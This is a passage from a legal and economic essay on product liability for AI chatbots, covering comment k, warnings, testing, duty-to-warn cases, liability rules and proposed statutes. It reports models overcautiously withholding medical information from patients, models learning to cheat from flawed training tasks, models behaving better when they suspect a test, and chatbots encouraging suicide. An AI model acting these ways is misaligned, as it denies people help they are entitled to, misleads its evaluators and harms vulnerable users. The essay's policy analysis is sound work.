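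Those terms are long, and people accept them well before any dangerous conversation. Elizabeth Kearl's mother, by contrast, read a single page of odds and alternatives just before she decided about the vaccine. Even Arnold & Porter, which advises defendants, says that warning claims often depend on visibility, timing and repetition. It suggests that companies consider warning people at moments of heightened risk and again during long sessions.

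A product's design can also undercut its warnings. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room*, a guest post on the law firm's site, doubts that a disclaimer alone is enough for a product that takes in medical records, analyses symptoms and suggests whether to seek care. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in the Shamblin suit against OpenAI similarly claim that ChatGPT's humanlike manner concealed its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. If they are right, a line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot makes mistakes would be inadequate, because it does not warn about emotional dependence.

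Developers also publish system cards, which are technical reports on how a model behaved in testing. A hospital or a software company can study one before building a product on the model. Ordinary users rarely read them, so for those users a system card mainly proves that the developer knew about a danger it did not mention on the screen.

A notice modelled on the Kearl sheet might warn that the chatbot sometimes agrees with false or dangerous beliefs in long conversations, give a rough frequency, and offer a way to reach a person. The developer could show it when a detector finds signs of a crisis. Most of these detections would be false alarms, but an unnecessary notice takes only a few seconds to read. Showing the notice in every conversation would teach people to ignore it.

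Some of the people most at risk cannot use a warning. For children, the obvious answer is to warn the parents, as in the case of four-month-old Elizabeth Kearl. Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know that he was using Character A.I., and his parents had already taken away his phone. A clear warning to his parents about the app might have changed what they did next.

An adult with delusions often has nobody else to receive the warning, and may treat a notice on the screen as part of the delusion. The family then has trouble proving causation. Under *Himes*, a patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused the treatment. The court chose the prudent-person standard because injured patients are poor judges of what they would have done. If a court used the same test for chatbots,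 it would have to decide whether the prudent person shares the user's delusions.

The developer will argue that no warning would have stopped such a user. If the court agrees, the warning claim fails, but the developer has also admitted that its warnings did not protect this person. That admission weakens a comment k defence, which excuses a danger partly because people who know about it can decide whether to accept it. A judge could reasonably refuse the defence for dangers to people whom the developer knows its warnings will not reach.

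### What proper preparation could require

For a vaccine, comment k's condition of proper preparation means that the dose was made as intended. On the same reading, a developer would fail the condition only through a slip, such as releasing the wrong version or leaving a filter off. A court could reasonably require more, because flawed practice tasks like those Anthropic found in its own training can teach a model to cheat, which resembles contamination in a vaccine factory more than a design choice. Under *Toner* and *Borel*, a seller also had to test its product.

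If a developer's alignment tests showed that a new model deceives users and strays outside its authorised tasks, and the developer released it anyway, it would have great difficulty defending a negligence claim. Large developers already test their models before release, so they could hardly argue that such tests are impractical.

Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, the later Claude models attacked less but also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Drug trials do not have this problem, since a drug has the same chemistry inside a trial as outside it. A developer relying on good test results should therefore have to show how often the model suspected a test, and how it behaved when it did not suspect one.

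Some dangers will appear only after release because they are too rare for testing to catch reliably. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At that rate, 700 million people each having one conversation a week would receive 7,000 dangerous replies every week. Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on difficult conversations, as OpenAI does, but they learn less about how often failures happen in ordinary use.

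### Monitoring and updates

A developer that runs its own model can see users' conversations and change the model's next reply to every user, whereas a vaccine maker cannot change a dose that has already been injected. Any risk the developer discovers in those conversations becomes a known risk that it has to warn about. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of this control, so a court would have reason to expect it to do more testing before release.

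*Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit filed in March 2026, shows how a company's response can matter more than its model's design. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, carried on a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could be together. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. The complaint says Google never restricted the account, even after Gavalas uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. Google might be able to prove that nobody knows how to stop a model from ever replying like this, but it would still have to explain why the flags led to no action.

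A guest author for the law firm Reed Smith describes a related argument about negligence. Companies already protect copyright with technology that can detect forbidden material and end a conversation, and plaintiffs ask why they did not use it to protect people. The comparison is a little unfair, since recognising a song lyric is easier than recognising despair, but the technology does show that a chatbot can end a conversation.

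Some plaintiffs go further and argue that a company takes on a legal duty when it sets up safety teams and advertises its concern for users' wellbeing. Arnold & Porter reports that courts have not accepted a broad version of this theory. General statements of good intentions are probably too vague to create a duty, and penalising them would encourage companies to say nothing. But if a company makes a specific promise, such as to alert parents when a child shows signs of suicidal planning, and parents rely on it, the company should have to use reasonable care in carrying it out.

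### A duty to protect other people

Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Lior counts 29 states that impose such a duty and 17 more that allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

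Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a narrow version for AI companies, prompted by a mass shooting in Canada. OpenAI suspended Jesse Van Roostelaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated systems flagged her conversations and staff reviewed them. The company considered telling the police but decided the conversations did not show an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026 she killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

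If a chatbot helped a gunman plan an attack, the victims' families might not need *Tarasoff*. They could rely on California's general rule, repeated by the majority in *Gilead*, that anyone who creates a risk, or makes another person's position worse, owes ordinary care. They would need *Tarasoff* if the user merely disclosed a plan and the company did nothing, and the law is less favourable to them in that case. Chief Justice Guerrero, writing separately in *Gilead*, noted that the duty to warn outsiders depends on a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. A therapist clearly has one with a patient, but a company may not have one with each of several hundred million users, although the families' argument is stronger if its staff have read and discussed the user's conversations. As of April 2026, OpenAI had not published Van Roostelaar's conversations, so outsiders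 could not tell which rule would fit.

Predicting violence is the main difficulty. Even trained therapists do it poorly, and the *Tarasoff* court held them to the ordinary skill of their profession. Content reviewers at AI companies have no established professional standards for a court to apply. The threat in *Tarasoff* also had a named victim, whereas a user who talks about violence in general may threaten nobody in particular.

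Privacy is also a concern, because a therapist has a limited number of patients, while an AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people. A broad duty would encourage companies to monitor everyone and report what they found to governments. It could also encourage companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything that triggers the duty. Lior expects courts to reject that kind of deliberate ignorance now that the harms are well known.

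Lior would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems already flag. The company might then restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the police or an emergency contact the user has chosen. This seems workable if a person reviews each case before anyone calls the police, because false alarms would be very common. But restricting an account is a weak precaution on its own, since Van Roostelaar had lost hers eight months before the shooting.

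### Holding back a safer model

A developer may have a safer model that it has not released. California's highest court recently considered a similar complaint about a drug. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV medicine, TDF, that saved many lives but could damage the kidneys and bones. In the early 2000s it tested a related compound, TAF, in a 14-day trial, giving it to 20 of the 30 participants. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired. Patients injured by TDF alleged that Gilead had known TAF was safer and had delayed it to protect its sales. Gilead denied both allegations. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective, so their negligence claim depended entirely on the delay.

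An appeals court let the claim proceed in 2024, and in August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. Justice Groban's majority opinion expressed serious doubt that a maker can be negligent over a product with no defect, but left that question open. He held that, even if it can, a drug maker has no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell a safer one. His reasons were mostly about uncertainty and cost:

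- Small early trials cannot establish that one drug is safer than another.
- Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials win FDA approval, and a doctor might have prescribed TDF even if TAF had been available.
- Gilead estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million.
- Companies that feared such lawsuits might stop investigating backup drugs.

Justice Evans argued in dissent that what Gilead could have known was a question of fact, which a jury should have decided instead of the majority. Juries already judge equally complicated science when they decide whether a drug is defective. She also thought that a company with exclusive rights to a drug has a strong financial reason to delay replacing it.

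Groban did not decide whether the ruling extends to other industries, though he worried that the patients' theory could make a carmaker liable for not offering automatic braking sooner. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF had not completed large trials or received approval at the time.

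A finished AI model would be in a different position. Suppose a developer tests its current model and a new one on 5,000 difficult crisis conversations each. The current model mishandles 300 and the new one 100, but the company holds the new one back for six months to launch it with a more expensive subscription. Even allowing for models that recognise tests, the developer would have far better evidence than Gilead had. No agency has to approve the new model, and no doctor has to choose it for each user. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in 2025, restoring the earlier version took about a day. Most of Groban's reasons would carry little weight here, though they would carry more if the new model were still in training, or if it handled crises better but gave more help to hackers. A company may also be holding a model back because it is more dangerous than the current one.

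The family would seldom need to rely on the delay, however. It could argue that the current model was defective and present the unreleased model as the safer design. Groban left that argument open even for drugs, since a patient can still try to prove negligent design by pointing to a better alternative that was worth the burden of adopting. The unreleased model would also make it very hard for the developer to prove that the danger was unavoidable, so the comment k defence would probably fail first. *Gilead* would mainly help a developer whose unreleased model a court considered a different product, for example because it was much slower or cost ten times as much to run.

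## How each liability rule affects spending on safety

In *Gilead*, Justice Groban refused to create a duty partly because he expected drug companies to respond by investigating fewer backup drugs. A judge deciding whether comment k covers AI can similarly predict how much a developer would spend on safeguards under each rule.

### One company under four rules

Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $50 million, $100 million or $150 million a year on safeguards, and its model would then cause $200 million, $120 million, $60 million or $40 million in injuries, respectively. Spending $100 million is best for society because it minimizes the combined cost of safeguards and injuries. Another $50 million would prevent only $20 million of harm.

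The table gives costs in millions of dollars. A company that cares only about money will pick the row with the lowest figure in the column for its state's rule. Every rule also requires a warning, which costs $5 million and does not appear in the table.

| Safeguards | Injuries | Cost to society, and to the company under strict liability | Cost to the company under negligence, or if judges apply comment k case by case | Same rules, if the court can verify only $50 million of care | Cost to the company if comment k protects all models |
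|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 50 | 120 | 170 | 170 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 40 | 190 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Strict liability here means the company pays for every injury its model causes, which is stricter than most states' design tests. Under this rule the company's costs equal society's, so it spends $100 million on safeguards and pays its victims $60 million.

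Under negligence, a court that sets the standard correctly will find the company careless if it spends less than $100 million on safety. The company therefore spends $100 million and pays no damages. (The table assumes that a careless company pays for all the injuries. If it paid only for those that proper care would have prevented, spending $50 million on safety would cost it $110 million in total, still more than the $100 million cost of proper care.) Strict liability leads to the same safeguards, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $60 million in injury costs.

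Comment k applied case by case gives the same result if judges excuse only developers that have adopted every reasonable safeguard. If comment k protects all models, the company publishes its $5 million warning and buys no safeguards, and victims bear the full $200 million. This assumes that no negligence claim succeeds. Negligence claims can survive comment k, so blanket protection does less harm where juries are good at recognising carelessness.

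Jurors may not be able to judge all of a company's safety measures. Suppose $50 million pays for visible measures, such as age checks, filters and crisis messages, and another $50 million pays for checking training tasks and searching for rare failures. If jurors can judge only the visible measures, the company can skip the rest without being found negligent. It saves $50 million, and its victims suffer another $60 million of harm. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the injuries whether or not jurors can judge its safety measures.

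A judge applying comment k case by case could also refuse the defence to a developer that cannot prove its hidden work was adequate. That would push the developer towards spending $100 million, but only in a state whose ordinary design test is strict. In other states, a developer that loses the defence faces a design test much like negligence.

### Research that a court would not require

Suppose a $30 million research project would cut the remaining harm from $60 million to $10 million, a net gain to society of $20 million. Under strict liability the company would save $50 million in damages, so it would pay for the project. Under negligence it already pays nothing for those injuries, so the project would cost it $30 million and save it nothing. The project might also create new costs, because courts would expect the company to use the new safeguard once it existed. Comment k could have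 the same effect, since a seller loses its protection for whatever it distributes after someone develops a safer design.

A court could in theory find a company negligent for not doing the research. *Toner* and *Borel* required sellers to test their products and keep up with existing knowledge, but jurors would find it much harder to judge an experiment that nobody ran. The project in the example is worth its cost only if its chance of success exceeds 60%, and a jury would have to estimate that chance years later.

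Strict liability does not guarantee that the research gets done either. If five developers each caused a fifth of the remaining harm, each would save only $10 million, so none would spend $30 million alone. Developers would fund the research only if they shared the cost or the discoverer could sell the method to its rivals.

### When the company pays for only part of the harm

The table assumes that every injured person sues and wins the right amount. If only one in four did, a company under strict liability would pay $50 million in damages with no safeguards, or $80 million in total if it spent $50 million on safeguards, so it would buy none. Punitive damages can make up some of the shortfall in damages, which is one reason Ramakrishnan would not abolish them.

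Jurors may also put some of the blame on the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system, which no court can order to pay. The researchers then explained this and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the company running the system and the person using it. Where participants had blamed the AI, the blame moved to the victim or the user 27% to 73% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted.

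If jurors assigned a quarter of the fault to victims in the table's example, the company would pay three-quarters of the harm. Its total cost would be $140 million if it spent $50 million on safety and $145 million if it spent $100 million, so it would stop at $50 million. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing, which would weaken the incentive further.

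The experiment is only suggestive for chatbot deaths, because participants decided alone and online, and none of the four scenarios was a suicide. In a suicide case the user is usually the victim, so any blame shifted to the user would reduce what the family recovers. But juries may be harsher on a large company. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of injured people.

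Juries can also award too much. In the example, awards would have to reach two and a half times the real harm before the company would spend $150 million on safeguards, though it might withdraw the model before then. Under negligence, juries may find careful companies liable by mistake, and settlements and legal fees cost money even when the company has done nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can therefore deter too much and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early.

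### Harms larger than the company

Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Spending $10 million on safety would cut the chance from 2% to 1%, $50 million would cut it to 0.5%, and $200 million would cut it to 0.1%. The $200 million option would be best for society, because the extra $150 million spent beyond the $50 million option prevents $800 million of expected harm.

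But the developer can lose only its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the $10 million option has an expected cost of $60 million, including the 1% chance of losing everything. The expected cost is $75 million for the $50 million option and $205 million for the $200 million option, so the developer picks the $10 million option.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for such dangers because a careful company can keep its assets even if the catastrophe happens. Its lawyers can then tell the managers that good testing protects the company, which they cannot say under strict liability. On these figures, negligence has a limited advantage. The company will adopt the $50 million option if a court accepts it as careful enough, but if the court insists on the $200 million option, the company will do better to spend $10 million and risk losing in court. No liability rule leads a company to the best option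 when it has so little to lose compared with the harm.

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion, so the problem arises for them only in bigger disasters. Ramakrishnan warns that after such a disaster, a company facing ruin might take even greater risks, because only a huge success would let it pay the damages. In AI, that could mean racing faster towards more powerful models.

### Insurance

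Traynor's case for strict liability depended partly on the manufacturer's ability to insure itself and spread the cost. A large developer can spread some costs without an insurer. If it divided $60 million among 700 million users, each would pay less than nine cents a year. It could not do this with the cost of a catastrophe. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. The company's insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", for which no insurer could compensate anyone.

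Smaller companies may struggle to insure even ordinary injuries. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, explains why the usual policies probably exclude chatbot injuries. General liability insurance covers "bodily injury" from an accident. Most courts do not count emotional harm as bodily injury, and families often allege that a company designed its chatbot to be addictive, which may not count as an accident. Insurance for professional mistakes usually excludes bodily injury. Neither policy might therefore cover a suicide after months of conversation, since the harm could be treated as emotional under the first and bodily under the second.

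Insurers are also adding explicit exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports how widely the standard clause has spread among general liability policies. State-licensed insurers offer nothing to replace the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers sell special AI policies, which cover failures such as invented facts or a model that performs worse over time. But one of them told Henson that its policy would probably not cover injuries like Sewell Setzer's.

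A lack of insurance could increase or reduce safety. An uninsured company with enough money to pay for the injuries it causes bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to prevent them. A start-up with little money may go bankrupt, leaving its victims with nothing. Henson expects many small firms to fail or stay out of the industry.

Insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if every company pays the same premium. But an insurer that inspected companies and charged the careful ones less could reward hidden safety work that jurors cannot judge.

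### Benefits the company does not receive

Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its product does, but the company receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a companion app would earn its developer $130 million a year before spending on safety. Under strict liability, safeguards and damages would cost at least $160 million, so the developer would withdraw the app. Under negligence, the developer would spend $100 million on safeguards, keep $30 million and release the app.

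The better result depends on what users gain beyond the price they pay. If they gain $80 million, the app is worth $50 million more to society than it costs, and strict liability has kept a worthwhile product off the market. If they gain only $10 million, society loses $20 million because negligence lets the developer sell the app.

Economists have long used the second possibility as an argument for strict liability. Under negligence, courts judge how carefully people do something and seldom whether they should do it at all. A truck driver who takes a long route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that careless. A driver who had to pay for every accident would have a reason to take the long route only if the scenery were worth the risk. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this argument to AI. Weil argues that if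 current science cannot predict or prevent some harmful behaviour, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victim loses.

Those are the dangers that comment k is meant to cover, so Weil's argument also counts against the defence. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about dangerous behaviour by claiming that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and expects that such a claim would expose the developer to punitive damages. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

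The reply works for a model that clearly should not have been released. It works less well for a useful chatbot that causes a small number of terrible injuries, because judges are reluctant to rule that a whole product should not have been released. For those injuries, Weil seems right that negligence would leave the victims to bear the loss.

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for a general-purpose model. A developer with a generous subsidy would still gain by blocking any answer that might lead to a lawsuit. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, and it probably lacks the expertise to do that.

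### Closing off whole subjects

A developer that fears lawsuits can also keep its product on sale but make it less useful. Ramakrishnan imagines a company deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to say very little, even though most people who ask have good reasons.

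Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, makes a broader version of the argument for FIRE, the free-speech organisation. Unlike a newspaper, which can check every sentence before printing it, an AI developer cannot check every reply, so Tone expects developers to use blunt tools, which could include "closing off whole subjects". Practical questions, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom, might be the first that developers block. Courts rejected similar claims against the publishers of *Dungeons & Dragons* and over an Ozzy Osbourne song partly because they feared this effect, and Tone would apply the same reasoning to most negligence claims as well as to product liability.

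Developers have more precise tools than refusing to discuss a subject, though. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, had little effect on ordinary conversations. Developers also lose customers when their chatbots refuse too much. The argument has little bearing on claims about missing age checks or agents that break into other people's computers, which Tone agrees belong to ordinary tort law. It is strongest for correct or plausible answers to risky practical questions, where a court could protect developers by requiring proof of carelessness.

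Models may already be too cautious about medicine. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras reports that the six leading models in his IatroBench study withhold important medical information from ordinary people but give it to someone who appears to be a doctor. In his example, a patient has persistent headaches, worsening side vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot mentions eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a doctor describes the same symptoms, it names a possible pituitary tumour and recommends a scan.

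Gringras argues that withholding fuller answers from patients creates a liability of its own. Someone who volunteers to help another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger, and a vague, reassuring answer may stop a worried patient from seeing a doctor. If the patient's family sued, they would not have to invent a safer design, because the company already gives doctors the fuller answer. Gringras points out that withholding does the most harm where people have no doctor to ask.

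This is a good answer to a company that thinks silence is legally safe. But the study does not show that fear of lawsuits caused the withholding, since a developer might also want to avoid frightening people or misleading those who cannot judge a technical answer. People harmed by frank answers would also probably sue more often than people harmed by vague ones. Suppose frank answers send 500 people to a doctor in time and lead 20 others to harm themselves. The 20 have a chat log that shows what went wrong. If the company gave vague answers instead, the 500 would seldom find out that those answers had harmed them. Unless courts accept claims like the ones Gringras describes, a company that thinks only about lawsuits will prefer the vague answer.

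### Finding and disclosing risks

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from learning about its product. If it tests a model and records a danger, plaintiffs can use the record to prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason to avoid testing. The problem is worse for AI because regulators require less testing.

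Suppose ten families are suing a developer for $10 million each, and each has a 20% chance of winning. A $1 million study would raise that chance to 60% by showing how the model caused the injuries. It would also let engineers fix the fault and prevent $30 million of future harm. The study would benefit society, but the developer would expect to pay the ten families another $40 million. If future victims would also have had a 20% chance of winning without the study, the fix would save the developer $6 million in expected damages, and the study would leave it $35 million worse off.

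Strict liability would not solve this. Juries award more against a company that knew about a danger, even when the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. Evidence that a product caused the harm also costs the company more under strict liability, because the plaintiff has to prove little else.

A developer may choose a riskier way of releasing a model to avoid leaving evidence. If it runs the model itself, it will have logs, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Negligence lets a jury punish the developer for choosing the riskier release without a good reason, but strict liability does not.

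Comment k could improve matters if judges apply it case by case, because the developer would have to produce its tests to get the defence. In the example, it would run the study if the defence were worth more than $35 million to it. But if a study revealed a fixable danger, the developer would lose the defence for later injuries. Developers would therefore have a reason to prefer studies that are likely to conclude that a danger cannot be removed, and judges would have to look closely at who designed the tests.

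Blanket protection would leave much of the problem in place, because people could still sue over warnings, and those claims depend on what the company knew or could have known. Courts have tried to stop companies from benefiting from ignorance by holding them to the knowledge of experts. That works for asbestos, because outside doctors could study the workers who breathed it, but it works less well when the company employs most of the experts and holds the records of the conversations.

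Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case and had not looked for the harm, disclosed it or hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the company's directors could be personally liable for failing to hire evaluators. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would be enough and wants independent bodies with the power to make developers investigate before anyone is hurt.

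Lawsuits do not always stop companies from publishing information about risks. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But one published estimate is weak evidence about the overall effect of lawsuits, because nobody outside the industry can count the studies that companies decided not to run.

### Evidence from vaccines and implants

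The best-known case of lawsuits driving out a useful product is the DTP vaccine. In *Bruesewitz*, Justice Scalia wrote that two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it in the 1980s as suits multiplied. The remaining company estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Ramakrishnan cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that after Congress shielded the manufacturers and created a compensation scheme, vaccine research flourished and prices partly stabilised.

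The episode is weak evidence, however, of what comment k would do for AI. When the manufacturers left the market, the highest courts of California, Idaho and Utah had not ruled on the comment, so nobody can tell whether its protection would have kept them there. A cheap vaccine was also much easier to drive off the market than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be. OpenAI has kept releasing new models while dozens of families sue it, although nobody knows what it would have released without the lawsuits.

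The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the effect of liability risk on innovation in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, after the small company that made their failed jaw implants went bankrupt, patients began suing DuPont, which had supplied the implants' Teflon. Large suppliers became unwilling to sell plastics to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies and found that implant patents fell by about a third, while patents for the plastics hardly changed.

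The study is relevant to general-purpose models because they are also parts of other companies' products. If courts accept the theory that Judge Conway allowed against Google, a developer might stop licensing its model to companion apps or medical start-ups, and products that nobody had sued over would disappear. The parallel is imperfect because the suppliers gave up very little revenue by leaving the implant market, while licensing is a large part of some AI developers' business.

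Patents also measure how much inventors produce and are a poor measure of safety. An earlier study by the same two economists found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. Liability can therefore reduce innovation in risky products and increase it in the tools that make them safer. The $30 million research project in the example depends on the second effect.

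### What the companies changed after the suits

Character Technologies announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line, along with new protections for minors, at about the time Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. A year later it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and introduced parental controls the following month.

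The dates suggest that the suits mattered, but other pressures came at the same time. Newspapers were reporting the deaths, and in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven chatbot companies to supply information, as Gringras notes. OpenAI said some of its work was already under way. It had withdrawn its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, so it fixed at least one safety problem without a suit from a bereaved family.

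The suits may have worked mainly through publicity. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. If that holds for AI, a complaint quoted in newspapers could change a company's behaviour years before any verdict, whatever defence the company later raises.

Comparing the companies that families sued with those they did not would be of limited help, because every developer can read the complaints and may change its product to avoid being sued. Internal documents would be better evidence, and the San Francisco cases may bring out some that show when and why OpenAI decided to add parental controls. Even those documents could not show which liability rule works best, because the companies made these changes before any court had decided which rule applied.

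## Statutes that would grant, limit or replace the defence

A legislature can settle which liability rule applies to AI without waiting for a suitable case to reach the courts. It can define chatbots as products and grant or abolish a comment k defence. It can also tax an industry to compensate the people it injures, which a court cannot do. Congress did that for vaccines in 1986. Several proposals in Congress would change the legal position of AI developers. In the European Union, new rules on defective products, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026.

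### The vaccine bargain

When a vaccine maker wins under comment k, the injured child usually gets nothing. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 also protects makers, but it compensates many of the children. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption* explains that a family must first go to a federal tribunal known as the Vaccine Court and can sue the manufacturer only afterwards, within limits. The family does not have to prove to the tribunal that the vaccine was defective or that its maker was careless. If the child's injury is on an official table and began within the listed time after the dose, the tribunal presumes that the vaccine caused it. The program pays $250,000 for a death and up to the same amount for pain and suffering. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents.

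In return for protection, the makers accepted the tax (much of which buyers presumably pay) and duties to keep records of each batch and report hazards, and they remained under the FDA's control. They can still face suits over a badly made dose or a missing warning, because Congress copied comment k's conditions of proper preparation and proper warnings into the U.S. Code (2008). But Congress made the warnings condition easier to meet, since a court presumes that the warnings were proper if the maker followed the FDA's requirements in all material respects.

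Some families still receive no compensation. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Hannah Bruesewitz's parents lost in the Vaccine Court, rejected its judgment and sued, but the Supreme Court barred their design-defect claim.

A similar fund for chatbots would be hard to design. The official table works because vaccine injuries tend to begin within hours or days of a dose, but a suicide may follow months of conversation. In August 2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. If they die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, that is 63,000 deaths a year. Paying $250,000 for each would take nearly $16 billion a year, mostly for deaths that had nothing to do with a chatbot. The fund could pay only where the chat log showed that the model had encouraged the suicide, but an official would then have to judge the replies in every case, which would make the process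 more like a trial.

A flat tax also gives a company no reason to be safer than its rivals. Congress could tax each model according to how often it fails, if someone outside the company could measure that reliably.

### Approval before release and lawsuits afterwards

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes regulating AI more like a drug, with strict review by a public authority before release and product liability suits after someone is hurt (*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

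Sharkey wants both regulation and lawsuits because each supplies information that the other lacks. A regulator sees the test data before a drug goes on sale, but new dangers almost always appear once a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits pushes the manufacturer to keep looking for those dangers and to report them, and the regulator can then tighten its requirements. Sharkey thinks lawsuits could make AI companies produce such information until regulators know enough to write good rules.

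Sharkey's proposal could unintentionally revive the comment k defence. Utah's highest court protects approved drugs from design claims because the FDA has already weighed their risks and benefits. If an agency approved AI models, developers would ask for the same treatment, and a court that agreed would bar many of the lawsuits her proposal relies on. Suits over warnings would survive, and she considers those especially useful. A legislature that wanted both agency approval and design claims would have to specify that approval is only evidence of a safe design.

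Approval also suits drugs better than models. A drug's formula stays the same for decades, whereas a developer may change a model's instructions several times in a month. An agency that reviewed every change would delay safety fixes. If it reviewed only the original release, its approval might apply to a system that nobody uses any more within a year.

### A federal product liability law for AI

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court. It would define AI systems as products, which would settle whether a chatbot is one. A system's design would include the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could therefore no longer argue that a harmful reply fell outside the design because no engineer had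 planned it.

An injured person could win by proving any of four things:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

On the last of these, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care", a phrase from section 402A.

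The bill contains no exception for dangers that nobody can remove. This hardly matters for a claim about careless design, because the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, as under the 1998 Restatement, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

The strict liability route is less clear. A developer would argue that senators who borrowed the words of section 402A also borrowed comment k, which explains them. A family could answer that liability despite all possible care leaves no room for the defence. That answer is weak, because section 402A contains the same phrase and comment k has accompanied it since 1965. The justices in *Bruesewitz* disagreed about how much of comment k Congress had imported with the word "unavoidable", so a bill that doesn't use the word would probably cause at least as much disagreement.

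The drafting also leaves unclear which claims require an alternative design. The requirement applies to claims that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of strict liability, but the text then refers to negligence. If judges followed that cross-reference, a family could win in strict liability without proposing a safer design, and comment k would then be very useful to the developer.

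Developers could still raise state-law defences in suits under state law. The bill would override a state's rules only where they conflict with it, and it would let states give people stronger protection. If Washington's courts extended comment k to chatbots, for example, developers could use it against claims under Washington law. The family could avoid that defence by filing under the federal act instead.

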